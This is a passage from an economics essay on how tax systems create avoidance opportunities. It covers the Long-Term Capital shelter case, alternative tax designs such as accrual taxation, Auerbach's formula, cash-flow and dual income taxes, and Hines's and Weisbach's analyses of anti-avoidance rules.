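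Blair-Stanek and colleagues don't say how many of the 21 clever schemes rely on basis, but the eight strategies involving employee benefits seem less likely to do so than those involving partnerships or companies. The entry *Tax Shelters* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics attributes shelters more broadly to unintended gaps in the tax base that often result from "subtle mismatches in complex tax rules". That description fits the trust scheme well, but it could fit almost any shelter and doesn't help predict where the next gap will appear.

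### The Long-Term Capital case

The best-documented scheme of this kind involved Long-Term Capital, a hedge fund whose partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, winners of the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. On December 30, 1997, the fund sold some preferred shares for $1,078,400 and claimed a basis of $107,136,628. The $106 million loss would have saved about $42 million in tax if set against short-term trading gains, which were taxed at up to 39.6 percent. Scholes, the co-author of a book on taxes and business strategy, was in charge of the deal.

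The shares came from a series of leases, described by the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut in *Long Term Capital Holdings v. United States of America*. A British-run company called Onslow leased computers from a subsidiary of General Electric and sublet them to an American partnership. In one deal in July 1995, the partnership borrowed $46.1 million from Barclays and prepaid Onslow $46.6 million in rent. Onslow owed no US tax because it was foreign, and no British tax yet because Britain taxed prepaid rent only as it fell due.

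A month later, before any rent fell due, Onslow transferred the money and its own duty to pay rent on the computers to an American company in exchange for preferred shares. The rent it owed was worth almost as much as the money, so Onslow received only about $1 of shares for every $100 of prepaid rent. It treated this as a tax-free exchange, like the one in the land example, and claimed that the basis of the money carried over to the shares with no reduction for the duty to pay rent.

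The American companies in these deals used the money to pay the rent, which they deducted. Three deals produced about $100 million of deductions, worth $40 million in tax, in return for about $1 million of shares and several million dollars in fees for each deal. In 1996, Onslow contributed its shares to Long-Term Capital's partnership, which claimed the same basis. After Onslow sold its stake in October 1997, the fund sold the shares, and the partnership rules passed the loss to Long-Term Capital.

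The table follows $100 of prepaid rent. It leaves out the partnership that paid the rent, whose rents received and paid roughly cancel.

| Change in taxable income | As arranged | If Onslow had paid US tax like the others |
|---|---|---|
| Onslow receives the rent | none | +$100 |
| American company pays rent on the computers | −$100 | −$100 |
| Long-Term Capital sells the shares | −$99 | −$99 |
| Total | −$199 | −$99 |

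Stiglitz's principles cover the first $100 of the saving, which is arbitrage between taxpayers because the income went to an untaxed foreigner and the deduction to an American company. The other $99 would remain even if everyone paid the same rate, because nobody lost that money. *Understanding Long Term Capital* (Warren 2005) describes the scheme as the "cloning" of an artificial loss that promoters sold to two groups of taxpayers.

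Stiglitz testified at the trial as the government's expert, and the court relied on his testimony about whether the deal made sense without the tax savings. Long-Term Capital said it expected to earn fees on Onslow's investment. But it had lent Onslow most of the money and promised to buy back the stake for at least its original value, so it carried the risk of loss and kept only a quarter of any profit, plus a management fee. It could have kept all of the profit for the same risk by investing the money itself. It had also closed the fund to most new investors, which suggested to Stiglitz that it didn't think extra fees were worth having.

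He also asked why Long-Term Capital appeared to have paid nothing for such a valuable deduction. In a working market, the fund would have had to pay for it, just as buyers of tax-exempt bonds pay for the exemption by accepting lower interest. Either buyers considered the deduction worthless because the IRS was likely to challenge it, or the fund had hidden the payment, for example in a $1.2 million consulting contract with the bank that designed the leases. He said the evidence was too unclear to tell whether the fund had hidden a payment.

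The court found Stiglitz persuasive and ruled that the deal had no economic substance. It ruled in the alternative that Onslow had sold the shares to Long-Term Capital, so their basis was the price the fund paid. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed the judgment and a 40 percent penalty in *Long-Term Capital Holdings v. United States* (2005). Because the scheme failed on these grounds, the trial judge never decided whether Onslow had calculated its basis correctly under the statute. The case therefore shows how an artificial loss can arise on paper, but not whether the basis rules allowed it. The IRS put lease deals that create such shares on its list of abusive transactions, which supplied most of Shelter Check.

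### What predicts corporate avoidance

Researchers have recently taken a different approach to the causes of avoidance, studying why some companies pay less tax than others. In *Explaining Corporate Tax Avoidance*, Belnap, Kroeger and Thornock (2024) found that previously proposed theories had "very little total explanatory power". Fixed differences between managers, companies and business units explained the most.

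A later version of *Explaining Corporate Tax Avoidance* combines 31 variables from earlier studies and uses the Shapley value to calculate how much of the variation in tax rates to attribute to each. Suppose investment alone explains 10 percent of the variation, company size alone explains 6 percent and the two together explain 12 percent. Investment contributes 10 percentage points if it is added first and 6 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 8 points. Size contributes 6 or 2, so its share is 4. The shares add up to the 12 percent that the two explain together.

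Factors related to investment and operations ranked highest when the researchers measured avoidance by the effective tax rate, which is a company's tax divided by its profit before tax. The theory of deferral would predict roughly this, since fast deductions favour companies that buy a lot of equipment. But Congress intended these deductions, and a low tax rate doesn't show whether a company used a shelter or built a factory. The usual effective rate in published accounts is also a poor measure of deferral, because it counts postponed tax as a cost immediately.

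Texas McCombs' *What Makes Companies Dodge Taxes?* reports that differences between managers account for 24 percent of the variation in tax avoidance, and that executives take their tax habits with them when they change companies. Pay structures, boards and ownership explain relatively little. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that share-based pay has much influence on sheltering, although Desai and Dharmapala expected the effect of such pay to depend on how well a company's rules protect shareholders.

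These studies provide little evidence about the sources of tax avoidance, because they explain only why some companies avoid more tax than others. If a flaw in the law let every company cut its tax rate from 21 to 16 percent, the Treasury would lose almost a quarter of its corporate tax revenue, but the flaw would explain none of the differences between companies. A manager whose company pays less tax than its rivals under the same law may be better at finding the law's flaws or more willing to use them. The company's overall tax rate doesn't show whether she used deferral, arbitrage or an artificial loss.

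## What would a tax without these mismatches look like?

An income tax could in principle give people no reason to trade for tax purposes. Samuelson (1964) set out the conditions in *Tax Deductibility of Economic Depreciation to Insure Invariant Valuations*. The law would tax an asset's true income each year, which is the cash it pays plus any rise or minus any fall in its value. Lenders would pay tax on interest and borrowers would deduct it. Everyone would then put the same value on an asset, whatever their tax rate.

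To see why, let V be the asset's value, c the cash it pays in a year, dV/dt the yearly change in its value, r the interest rate and t the owner's tax rate. She can sell the asset and lend the money, or she can keep it. She is indifferent when both choices earn her the same amount after tax:

r(1 − t)V = (1 − t)(c + dV/dt)

The factor (1 − t) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving rV = c + dV/dt. People in the 12 and 37 percent brackets and an untaxed pension fund all solve this same equation, so they get the same V.

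Suppose the interest rate is 10 percent and a machine will bring in $55 after one year and $60.50 after two. An untaxed fund values each payment at $50 today, so the machine is worth $100 to it. After the first payment, the machine will be worth $55. The table shows the same machine owned by someone taxed at 40 percent, who can earn 6 percent after tax elsewhere.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
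| Cash received | $55.00 | $60.50 |
| Fall in the machine's value | $45.00 | $55.00 |
| Taxable income | $10.00 | $5.50 |
| Tax at 40 percent | $4.00 | $2.20 |
| Cash after tax | $51.00 | $58.30 |
| Present value at 6 percent | $48.11 | $51.89 |

The last row adds up to $100, so she would pay the same as the fund. If the law instead let owners deduct $70 in the first year and $30 in the second, the machine would be worth $100.53 to her and still $100 to the fund. She would then outbid the fund solely because of tax.

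Such a tax would end most of the trades in earlier sections. In the gold example, a woman taxed at 50 percent borrowed $100 from an untaxed fund and made $3. Under Samuelson's conditions, she would owe $5 on the gold's $10 rise and save $5 by deducting the interest, so she would make nothing. *Adjustment costs and the neutrality of income taxes* (Benge and Fane, 2006) shows that the result holds even if the tax rate changes from year to year, so an expected tax increase would not make anyone hurry to sell. *Economic Depreciation, Accrual Taxation, and the Samuelson Theorem* (Sims, 2012) shows that deducting true depreciation is equivalent to taxing value as it accrues, so the same rule covers a machine that wears out and a share that grows.

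Inflation doesn't change the result either. Benge and Fane point out that taxing nominal interest amounts to taxing real interest at a higher rate. If the interest rate is 5 percent and prices rise by 3 percent, a 37 percent tax on nominal interest is a 92.5 percent tax on real interest. All taxpayers would still value assets alike, but saving would be much less attractive.

### What the benchmark leaves out

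The result assumes that the tax doesn't change the cash an asset produces or the interest rate before tax. Benge and Fane stress that an income tax still reduces saving, and so must also reduce investment in a closed economy. The interest rate borrowers pay rises, and the rate savers keep after tax falls.

Menoncin and Panteghini (2008), in *The Johansson-Samuelson Theorem in General Equilibrium*, object that taxes also change interest rates and the price of risk. In their model, one consumer owns the only firm, and the government spends the revenue on things that don't benefit her. The tax leaves her with less to spend, which changes how much she minds waiting and taking risks. As a result, deducting true depreciation no longer keeps values unchanged under any of the most common types of utility function. To restore neutrality, the deduction would have to fluctuate with the firm's risk.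 This is a serious objection to the claim that such a tax would not affect investment, but it matters less for tax avoidance, because the consumer has nobody in a different tax bracket to trade with.

Samuelson's conditions also don't stop people from giving income away. A mother in the 37 percent bracket gains nothing by selling a bond to her adult daughter in the 12 percent bracket. But if she gives her daughter a $100,000 bond that pays 5 percent, the family saves $1,250 in tax a year.

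### Taxing gains every year

Accrual taxation at ordinary rates would put Samuelson's conditions into law. An investor with a hedge would report the gain on one side and the loss on the other in the same year, so selling the losing side early would bring no tax benefit. Since nobody could choose which losses to report, the $3,000 cap on deductible capital losses would have no purpose. Auerbach (1988), in *Retrospective Capital Gains Taxation*, counts removing the cap as an advantage because the cap discourages risky investment.

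Accrual taxation would also settle arguments about repairs. Suppose a landlord spends $10,000 on a new roof, which raises the value of his building by $10,000, and deducts the cost as maintenance. Today the deduction saves him $3,700 at 37 percent, and he pays perhaps $2,000 in tax on the gain when he sells the building years later. If the law taxed gains in value every year, the deduction and the gain would cancel. Stiglitz concluded that deducting maintenance in full would then give no tax advantage.

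The difficulties are valuation and cash. Nobody knows exactly what a private company or a plot of land is worth until someone buys it, and an owner may have to sell an indivisible asset to pay the tax. Auerbach notes that family businesses often have both problems.

Some gaps in an accrual tax may do less harm than they seem to. Benge and Fane consider a law that exempts gains in the value of city land but lets owners deduct the true depreciation of buildings. Because the supply of land is fixed, the incentive to build is the same as under a full accrual tax if construction can adjust cheaply, so the law doesn't cause the overbuilding one might expect. The exemption would still make land worth more to people in high tax brackets, so it would affect who owns it.

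### Charging for the delay

A government can avoid valuing assets every year by waiting until they are sold and then charging interest on the postponed tax. William Vickrey of Columbia University worked out a similar method for a person's whole income. He wanted people with unsteady incomes to pay no more tax than people with steady ones, and he wanted to remove any advantage from shifting income between years.

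Wisconsin had tried a simpler approach from 1928 to 1932, when it taxed people on their average income over three years. The state struggled to collect from people who had moved away, and during the Depression people objected to paying tax on the income of better years. Vickrey's method, which he called averaging, treats each tax payment as a deposit that earns interest. Every year, the taxpayer adds up all her income since the start, including interest on the taxes she has already paid. She looks up the tax on that total in an official table, then subtracts her past tax payments and the interest on them to find what she owes.

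Vickrey (1939), in *Averaging of Income for Income-Tax Purposes*, gives the example of a man who earned $9,200 in 1937 and $18,500 in 1938, with an interest rate of 5 percent. He paid $252 of tax for 1937. In 1938, the tax on his total income of $27,712.60 ($9,200 + $18,500 + $12.60 of interest on the earlier tax) was $1,204.02. He subtracted $264.60 for his earlier payment with interest and owed $939.42. If the law had taxed each year separately, he would have owed $1,065 for 1938, because his high income that year would have pushed him into higher brackets.

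If he had reported $5,000 of his 1938 income a year early, he would have paid $618 for 1937 and $555.12 for 1938. At 5 percent, these payments are worth exactly as much as the original ones, so he would have no reason to prefer either date.

The method removes the gain from postponement and from moving income between one's own good and bad years, but it doesn't affect differences between people. Vickrey thought it would also make many anti-avoidance rules unnecessary, including the one against wash sales. In his version, the taxpayer could estimate the value of her own assets each year, because a wrong estimate would only change when she paid, and interest would make up for that. He saw the main inconvenience as the Treasury's need for a different table for each number of years.

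Later proposals charge interest on each asset's gain separately, which requires knowing when the asset gained value. James Meade's committee in Britain and the economists Jerry Green and Eytan Sheshinski suggested assuming that its value grew at a steady rate between purchase and sale. Auerbach objected that this still rewards people for holding on to shares that rose early.

Suppose a share costs $100, doubles in its first year and then rises by 5 percent a year. The interest rate is also 5 percent, and the tax rate is 40 percent.

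| What the investor has after ten years | Sells after one year and lends the money | Keeps the share for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Tax at sale, no interest | $208.76 | $226.16 |
| Tax at sale with interest, assuming steady growth | $208.76 | $216.44 |
| Tax every year | $208.76 | $208.76 |

The interest charge removes a little more than half of the reward for waiting. The rest remains because a longer holding period spreads the first year's gain over more years on paper.

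Auerbach's own solution ignores the actual gain. When an investor sells an asset for A after holding it for s years, she pays

T = (1 − e^(−t × i × s)) × A

Here t is her tax rate, i is the safe interest rate and e is about 2.718. If the tax rate is 40 percent, the interest rate is 5 percent and she sells for $1,000 after ten years, she owes $181 and keeps $819. The purchase price doesn't appear in the formula. She keeps the same amount as if she had put $607, which grows to $1,000 before tax, into a safe investment at 5 percent ten years earlier and paid tax on the interest every year.

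Waiting to sell gains her nothing. Suppose the asset keeps growing at 5 percent for another ten years. If she holds it, it reaches $1,649, the tax is $544 and she keeps $1,105. If she sells at ten years, pays the $181 and reinvests the rest in the same asset, she also ends up with $1,105. Harvesting losses gains her nothing either, because the tax doesn't depend on whether she made a loss.

The drawback is that people with very different fortunes pay the same. Someone who bought the asset for $2,000 and lost half her money owes $181, and so does someone who bought it for $10. Auerbach argues that both accepted a fair gamble when they bought. A risky asset's expected extra return only compensates for its risk, so, valued in advance, the gamble was worth no more to them than a safe investment. This argument is weakest for company founders, because much of their gain is pay for their work and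 they didn't buy their shares at a fair market price. If a founder's shares cost almost nothing and sell for $1 billion after ten years, she would pay $181 million, while a 40 percent tax on her gain would take about $400 million.

### Taxing spending instead of income

A cash-flow tax on consumption does not require measuring gains. People deduct everything they save and pay tax on everything they withdraw or borrow, so the tax falls on what they spend. Debate about how taxes affect growth traditionally centred on whether to replace existing taxes with Nicholas Kaldor's version, the expenditure tax, according to Sinn's *Capital Income Taxation and Resource Allocation* (1987).

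The gold trade saves nothing under this tax either. The borrower reports the $100 loan and deducts the $100 she spends on gold. A year later she reports the $110 from selling the gold and deducts the $110 she repays. The amounts cancel in both years, and the calculation doesn't depend on depreciation schedules, inflation or the difference between interest and capital gains.

The tax doesn't reduce the ordinary return on saving, for the reason that Cary Brown identified. Benge and Fane explain this by comparing the government to a partner who pays a fixed share of every cost and takes the same share of every receipt. The partner owns part of each project but gives the other owner no reason to choose a different one. The main objection to the tax is that people who live on ordinary returns to capital would pay no tax on those returns, and the government would need higher rates to raise the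 same revenue.

A cash-flow tax with a single rate makes timing irrelevant, but Stiglitz warned that taxpayers can still exploit one with graduated rates. He considered *Blueprints*, a US proposal that would have divided assets into two groups. Savers would have deducted the cost of "registered" assets and paid tax on the proceeds. For "unregistered" assets, they would have received no deduction and paid no tax.

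Suppose Ann has a tax rate of 50 percent and owns $10,000 of unregistered assets, while Ben has a rate of 20 percent and owns $10,000 of registered assets. They swap, and sign a contract to swap back in a year at whatever the assets are then worth. Ann appears to have saved $10,000 and Ben to have spent $10,000, although neither has consumed anything. The interest rate is 5 percent.

| Change in tax | Now | Next year, assets up 5 percent | Next year, assets up 2 percent |
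|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −$5,000 | +$5,250 | +$5,100 |
| Ben | +$2,000 | −$2,100 | −$2,040 |
| Together | −$3,000 | +$3,150 | +$3,060 |
| Present value of the joint change | −$3,000 | +$3,000 | +$2,914 |

If the assets grow at the rate of interest, Ann and Ben have only borrowed $3,000 from the Treasury at the market rate. If the assets grow by 2 percent, they are $86 better off. If they expect growth of 8 percent, they can gain the same amount by swapping in the other direction. The swap would save nothing if Ann and Ben had the same tax rate. The gains are small for assets that everyone can price. But if Ann and Ben swap shares in a private company, they have a good deal of freedom to choose the price, and the tax office would again have to value assets that have no market price. Stiglitz thought this weakened one of the main arguments for a consumption tax, that it avoids such valuations.

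### One rate for everyone

Since Stiglitz thought most of the joint gain from avoidance came from differences between tax rates, he expected a flat rate to achieve a lot under either kind of tax. With a single rate, the government could even stop both taxing interest and allowing deductions for it. Suppose the rate is 30 percent and a loan pays 10 percent. After tax, the lender earns 7 percent and the borrower pays 7 percent. If interest became tax-free and non-deductible, the market rate would fall to 7 percent, leaving both in the same position as before. In a closed economy, the only net payer of interest is the government, which would pay less on its debt and collect less tax from its lenders.

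To remove these mismatches, a flat rate would have to apply to every type of income as well as to every person. If long-term gains were still taxed at only 40 percent of the ordinary rate, a borrower taxed at 30 percent could make $1.80 by buying $100 of gold with a loan from an untaxed fund. Pension funds, charities and foreigners would still pay no tax, so the rate would be the same only among those who pay. People could also still postpone tax, though Stiglitz argued that under a flat rate, taxing gains only at sale would cause relatively small distortions, at least for assets that wear out.

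Most flat-tax proposals exempt a basic amount of income, so the average rate rises with income. With an exemption of $30,000 and a rate of 25 percent, someone earning $60,000 pays 12.5 percent of her income and someone earning $1 million pays about 24 percent. The exemption also brings back a small opportunity for avoidance, because a parent can shift income to a child who hasn't used up her own exemption.

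The obvious objection to a flat rate is the loss of progressivity. Slemrod (1989), in *Optimal Taxation and Optimal Tax Systems*, reviews calculations of how steep an income tax should be. James Mirrlees found in 1971 that the best schedule was close to a flat rate, usually between 20 and 30 percent, even though his model valued redistribution. Nicholas Stern later assumed that people's work responds less to tax, and his central estimate of the best rate rose to 54 percent. But these models leave out avoidance, so they don't show how the redistribution lost under a flat rate compares with the avoidance trades it prevents. The result most often quoted against high top rates is that the highest earner should face a marginal rate of zero, but Stiglitz (2002), in *New perspectives on public finance*, notes that the best top rate can be quite high if incomes have no upper limit.

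### A separate tax on capital income

A dual income tax applies graduated rates to wages and a single lower rate to all capital income. Several Nordic countries adopted it in the early 1990s. Under this system, two people who lend to each other face the same tax rate on interest, whatever their wages. The drawback is a large gap between the tax rates on wages and capital income, which owner-managers can exploit by reporting their pay as profit.

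An allowance for the normal return closes most of that gap. The law applies the low rate to a normal return on the money the owner has invested and the wage rate to anything above it. Suppose an owner has put $1 million into her company, which makes $200,000 before paying her anything. The interest rate is 5 percent and the top rate on wages is 43 percent. The company pays 25 percent tax on its profit, and the owner pays 24 percent on distributions above an allowance of $37,500, which is the normal return of $50,000 after company tax.

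| | Takes no salary | Takes a salary of $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage tax at 43 percent | none | $64,500 |
| Company tax at 25 percent | $50,000 | $12,500 |
| Owner's tax above the allowance | $27,000 | none |
| Total | $77,000 | $77,000 |

If she is already in the top bracket, the label makes no difference, because a 25 percent tax followed by a 24 percent tax on the remainder comes to 43 percent. So nobody has to decide how much her work was worth. Norway's 2006 reform used an allowance of this kind.

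The design needs a reasonable choice of normal return. If the law sets it at 8 percent when safe investments pay 5, owners can have some of their pay taxed at the lower rate. Owners can still postpone tax if the law taxes gains only at sale, and borrowers can still deduct interest paid to lenders who owe no tax on it.

The five designs compare as follows.

| Design | Postponement | Different types of income | Different taxpayers |
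|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tax on gains, full rates | Gone | Gone | Trades no longer pay, gifts still do |
| Tax at sale with Auerbach's formula | No expected gain from waiting | Gone if all rates are equal | Same as above |
| Cash-flow consumption tax, graduated rates | Pays only if tax rates change | Gone | Remains |
| One flat rate on income | Remains | Gone if gains bear the full rate | Remains for exempt people and institutions |
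| Dual income tax with allowance | Remains for unsold gains | Normal returns still taxed less than wages | Gone for capital income, except with untaxed lenders |

### Proposals to tax unrealized gains

Politicians have mostly taken up the first two designs, and only for the rich. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Capital Gains Taxation and Deferral* mentions Senator Ron Wyden's 2019 white paper and Senator Michael Bennet's interest in accrual taxation in 2020. Wyden's later bill would tax the gains on billionaires' listed shares every year and add an interest charge when they sell other assets.

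President Biden's March 2024 budget proposed a 25 percent minimum tax on people with more than $100 million, counting their unrealized gains as income. The proposal, which Congress did not pass, included rules to address the usual objections. Between valuations, the government would assume that an unlisted asset's value grew at two percentage points above the five-year Treasury yield. People could pay the first year's tax over nine years and later years' taxes over five. Those who held mostly unlisted assets could choose to leave them out until sale and pay an extra charge for the delay.

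In June 2024, the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on the undistributed profits of foreign companies in *Moore v. United States*, without deciding whether the Constitution allows Congress to tax people on gains they haven't realized. Four of the nine justices indicated that it doesn't, so a tax like Biden's would face a serious legal challenge.

Australia's government planned an additional tax on retirement accounts above A$3 million that would have counted increases in the value of unsold assets. Farmers and business owners who held land in their accounts complained that they would have no cash to pay it, and in October 2025 the government dropped that part of the plan. In February 2026, the lower house of the Dutch parliament approved a 36 percent tax on actual returns to savings from 2028, including yearly gains on shares and bonds. Gains on property and on shares in start-ups would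 be taxed only at sale.

The largest enacted change in the United States, the 2025 tax act, adopted only half of a cash-flow tax. It made immediate deductions for equipment permanent, but it kept interest deductions without taxing the money that businesses borrow.

### Losses and deliberate preferences

A tax on unrealized gains also needs a rule for losses. Suppose an investor's shares rise by $100,000 one year and fall by $100,000 the next. At 40 percent she pays $40,000 after the first year. Unless the government refunds the money, she has paid tax despite having no overall gain. Refunding such payments would require the Treasury to pay out large sums after a market crash, when its other revenue is also falling. Carrying losses forward avoids those payouts but can leave her without compensation for years. Under Vickrey's method, the fall would reduce her tax on other income straight away,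 because her earlier payment would count as a credit with interest.

The Tax Foundation accepts that an interest charge at sale, often called a lookback charge, weakens the incentive to hold on to assets, but objects that it makes the tax code more complex and raises the tax on saving. Any design that ends deferral without cutting rates does raise the tax on saving. But legislatures that want a low tax on capital gains can provide it without deferral. Auerbach shows that his formula works with a lower rate for capital assets than for interest. With the current top rates of 20 percent on gains and 37 percent on interest, the investor who sold for $1,000 after ten years would pay about $76. The difference in rates would still reward people for turning interest into gains, but they would gain nothing by delaying a sale.

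A well-designed tax can also have trouble winning support because it gives little money away. Stiglitz, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, describes a proposed tax credit for companies that increased their investment. The credit would have encouraged new investment, but he says businesses didn't support it because it wouldn't have paid for projects they were going to carry out anyway.

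### The cost of running the tax

Comparisons of ideal taxes usually assume that collecting them costs nothing. Slemrod thinks this makes the comparisons a poor guide to policy. He cites an estimate that running the US income tax in the 1980s cost up to $35 billion a year, about 7 percent of the revenue, including the time and money taxpayers spent on their returns. This was more than twice recent estimates of the harm from taxing some company assets more heavily than others.

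In Slemrod's view, a tax is cheap to collect when it rests on transactions that officials can observe. A rise in the value of a painting isn't a transaction, and neither is the benefit of living in one's own house. He concluded that the choice between income and consumption taxes depends less on people's preferences about saving than on which tax a government can keep uniform in practice. David Bradford favoured taxing consumption because it is easier to measure than income. Others, including a committee of the American Bar Association, thought a consumption tax would be about as complicated as a comprehensive income tax. Slemrod suggested that an income tax with a broad base and a single rate might be nearly as simple as a consumption tax.

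In 2002, Stiglitz proposed another way to address the cost of collection. He would have raised the standard deduction to about $90,000, leaving at least two thirds of taxpayers with no income tax to pay or avoid. A value-added tax, which firms pay on what they add to the price of goods, would have replaced most of the revenue, along with environmental taxes. The remaining income taxpayers would have been those with the most to gain from deferral and conversion, but the IRS would have had far fewer returns to check.

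Slemrod describes a rule, from work by Shlomo Yitzhaki, for deciding how many goods to tax. A government should keep adding goods until the cost of administering the tax on one more equals the resulting reduction in distortion. Applied to unrealized gains, the rule favours starting with listed shares, whose prices brokers already record, and leaving out paintings and small firms. But a tax that stops at listed shares gives owners a reason to keep their companies private. A government applying the rule properly would have to weigh that new distortion against the money it saved on appraisers.

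## Does removing a mismatch work better than patching schemes?

Legislatures seldom adopt any of these designs in full. More often they pass a patch, a rule that stops one particular scheme but leaves the underlying mismatch in place. In the 1980s, the United States tried both patching and removing the mismatch on the same problem. In 1981, Congress cut the period over which owners deducted the cost of new commercial buildings from 48 years to 15. Hines (2002), in *On the Timeliness of Tax Reform*, describes how owners responded by "churning" their buildings, selling them after a few years so that the next owner could start the deductions again.

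Suppose an owner in the 50 percent bracket bought a building for $1 million and deducted a fifteenth of the cost each year. After five years she had deducted $333,333 and saved $166,667 in tax. If she then sold the building for $1 million, she paid $66,667 in tax, 20 percent of her $333,333 gain, and the buyer could deduct the whole $1 million over the next fifteen years.

Congress had not foreseen the churning. It lengthened the depreciation period to 18 years in 1984 and to 19 in 1985, which made churning less profitable, but deductions still saved tax at a higher rate than the gain was taxed. The 1986 reform slowed the deductions much further and removed the incentive to churn. It also closed the gap in rates for a few years, so we can't tell from this episode which change would have been enough on its own.

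### Why banning schemes can breed new ones

Patches might also do harm. Hines argues that banning each scheme as soon as it appears gives people a reason to invent more.

Suppose a firm in a competitive industry can spend $1 million to find a scheme that saves it $2 on each of the 800,000 units it sells. If its rivals can copy the scheme for free, competition pushes the price down by $2 and the saving goes to the customers. The firm would lose its $1 million, so it doesn't look for the scheme. Now suppose the government forbids anyone else to adopt the scheme but lets the inventor keep it. The ban works like a patent, so the price stays where it was and the inventor makes $600,000. In this case the government loses revenue it would have kept by doing nothing, because without the ban there would be no scheme.

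The argument weakens when an industry has few firms, because they may look for schemes even if everyone can copy them. Suppose demand falls in a straight line from 100 million units at a price of zero to none at $1, each unit costs 50 cents to supply, and a scheme would cut that cost by 10 cents for every firm. In the standard (Cournot) model of competition among a few firms, the scheme would raise each firm's profit by $1.22 million if there were two firms, but by only about $91,000 if there were ten.

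Other schemes don't affect prices at all, such as a new way of depreciating machines that a firm bought years ago. Hines models the search for them as a contest in which exactly one of n similar firms succeeds. The winner saves an amount M, and each loser gets a fraction α of M by copying. A government that reacts fast keeps α near zero. If τ is the tax rate, each firm spends

e = M × (1 − α) × (n − 1) ÷ (n² × (1 − τ))

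When everyone can copy in full, α is 1 and nobody spends anything. The table uses a scheme worth $10 million to each firm that has it, a tax rate of 35 percent, and Hines's assumption that each dollar of lost revenue costs society 25 cents because replacement taxes distort other decisions. The firms' spending is pure waste, and because they can deduct it, it also reduces tax revenue.

| | Tax lost | Spent on the search | Cost to society |
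|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms, copying allowed | $50.0 million | none | $12.5 million |
| Five firms, copying banned | $14.3 million | $12.3 million | $15.9 million |
| Ten firms, copying allowed | $100.0 million | none | $25.0 million |
| Ten firms, copying banned | $14.8 million | $13.8 million | $17.6 million |

With these numbers, the government should tolerate copying if there are fewer than seven firms and ban it if there are more. The ban always saves revenue in this model, so a finance ministry that looked only at revenue would ban copying too often. Hines warns against taking the sharp cutoff literally.

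A ban can also bring avoidance forward. Suppose setting up a scheme costs $1 million, or $650,000 after the deduction, and the interest rate is 10 percent. A firm whose yearly tax saving grows by 5 percent a year will wait until the saving reaches $65,000, enough to cover the interest on its outlay. Now suppose the government announces that nobody may start after this year. Because the saving will last forever and keep growing, it is worth twenty times its current amount, so any firm that would save at least $32,500 a year will join at once. A firm saving exactly $32,500 would otherwise have waited about fourteen years. Firms that would save less than that will never use the scheme, and the government has to weigh the revenue it keeps from them against the revenue it loses early from the others.

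Retroactive bans would avoid these problems by removing the inventor's reward, as the courts did when they denied Long-Term Capital's loss under the economic substance doctrine. Hines rules them out as a general policy because people might stop making ordinary investments if they feared that the tax rules could later change retroactively.

No one has directly tested Hines's model, and his own history of the 1986 reform only partly supports it. He read the official reasons for 238 provisions, and excessive avoidance was among them for 83. Only nine of those 83 provisions let existing users continue while stopping new ones, the policy that best protects an inventor. Another 69 ended the scheme for everyone from then on, so an inventor kept only what she had already saved. The other five applied retroactively. In most of these cases, the inventor's reward therefore depended on how long Congress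 took to act. The slower pace Hines recommends would have given her longer to use the scheme and given rivals time to copy it.

Hines compares faster and slower responses to schemes but doesn't model a reform that removes the mismatch behind them. His formula for the contest suggests that such a reform would reduce both the lost tax and the wasted effort, so the government wouldn't have to accept more of one to reduce the other. Effort is proportional to M, the amount that a successful scheme saves, and halving the gap in tax rates that a family of schemes exploits roughly halves M for all of them.

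### Where to draw a line

Often lawmakers can't remove a mismatch, at least not soon. In *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* (1999), Weisbach asks what they should do in the meantime. His starting point is that US law taxes people who sell an asset but not people who hold it. A hedge falls between selling and holding, so the law has to treat it as one or the other. The definition of economic income doesn't help draw this line, because a tax on economic income would apply to sellers and holders alike.

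Weisbach would draw tax lines where they cause the least waste. Suppose wheat and barley both cost $1 a bushel, people buy 100 bushels of each, and the government puts a 30 percent tax on wheat. If buyers don't react, the tax raises $30. If they switch half their wheat to barley, it raises $15, but they are worse off by more than $15 because they would have preferred the wheat. With a straight demand curve, the extra loss is about $7.50. This loss grows with the square of the tax rate and with the number of people who switch, so a line between two things that people regard as nearly the same causes the most waste and raises the least revenue.

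*An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (Weisbach 2000) concludes that the law should generally tax a new product like its closest substitute. In the 1990s, companies sold a security called MIPS, which counted as debt for tax purposes and as preferred shares for nearly everything else. A company that paid $7 a year on $100 of MIPS could deduct the $7 and, at a 35 percent tax rate, save $2.45. It could not deduct payments on preferred shares, which MIPS effectively replaced. If the Treasury had classed MIPS as shares, companies that went back to preferred shares would have paid the extra tax and otherwise changed little. Companies that borrowed from a bank instead would have paid no more tax than before and taken on more debt. Whether the law should class MIPS as debt or as shares therefore depends on which of these most companies would have done.

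The United States improved its tax rules by drawing a better line between corporations and partnerships. Corporations pay tax on their profits and their shareholders pay again on dividends, while a partnership's profits bear only the partners' tax. Until 1996, the Treasury distinguished the two by four features, including central management and unlimited life. Businesses paid lawyers to adjust these features, which was easy to do, so the test raised little tax. The new rule let most businesses choose how to be taxed and kept corporate tax for those whose shares trade publicly, a feature that a company can't easily give up. But companies soon used the same choice abroad, setting up businesses that one country treated as a corporation and the United States did not. By 1998 the Treasury was writing rules against these arrangements.

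### Changing how strongly people respond

Economists usually summarise the damage from an income tax with the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of an extra dollar that people keep rises by 1 percent. Many models treat this number as a result of people's tastes. Slemrod and Wojciech Kopczuk argued in 2002 that it also depends on the law, because high rates produce a large shelter industry only if the rules let people use shelters.

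Suppose a group reports $100 billion of income and the government raises its tax rate from 30 to 37 percent. People now keep 63 cents of each extra dollar instead of 70, which is 10 percent less. If the elasticity is 0.5, reported income falls by 5 percent and revenue rises from $30 billion to $35.15 billion. If better rules have cut the elasticity to 0.2, reported income falls by 2 percent and revenue reaches $36.26 billion.

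Slemrod and Kopczuk ask how much a government should spend to lower the elasticity of taxable income, for instance by auditing more returns or allowing fewer deductions. In the simplest case, the benefit is proportional to the waste the tax causes. If the waste is $5 billion a year, a rule that cuts the elasticity by a tenth is worth about $500 million a year, and the government should adopt it if it costs less than that. Governments that redistribute more gain more from a lower elasticity because they want higher tax rates.

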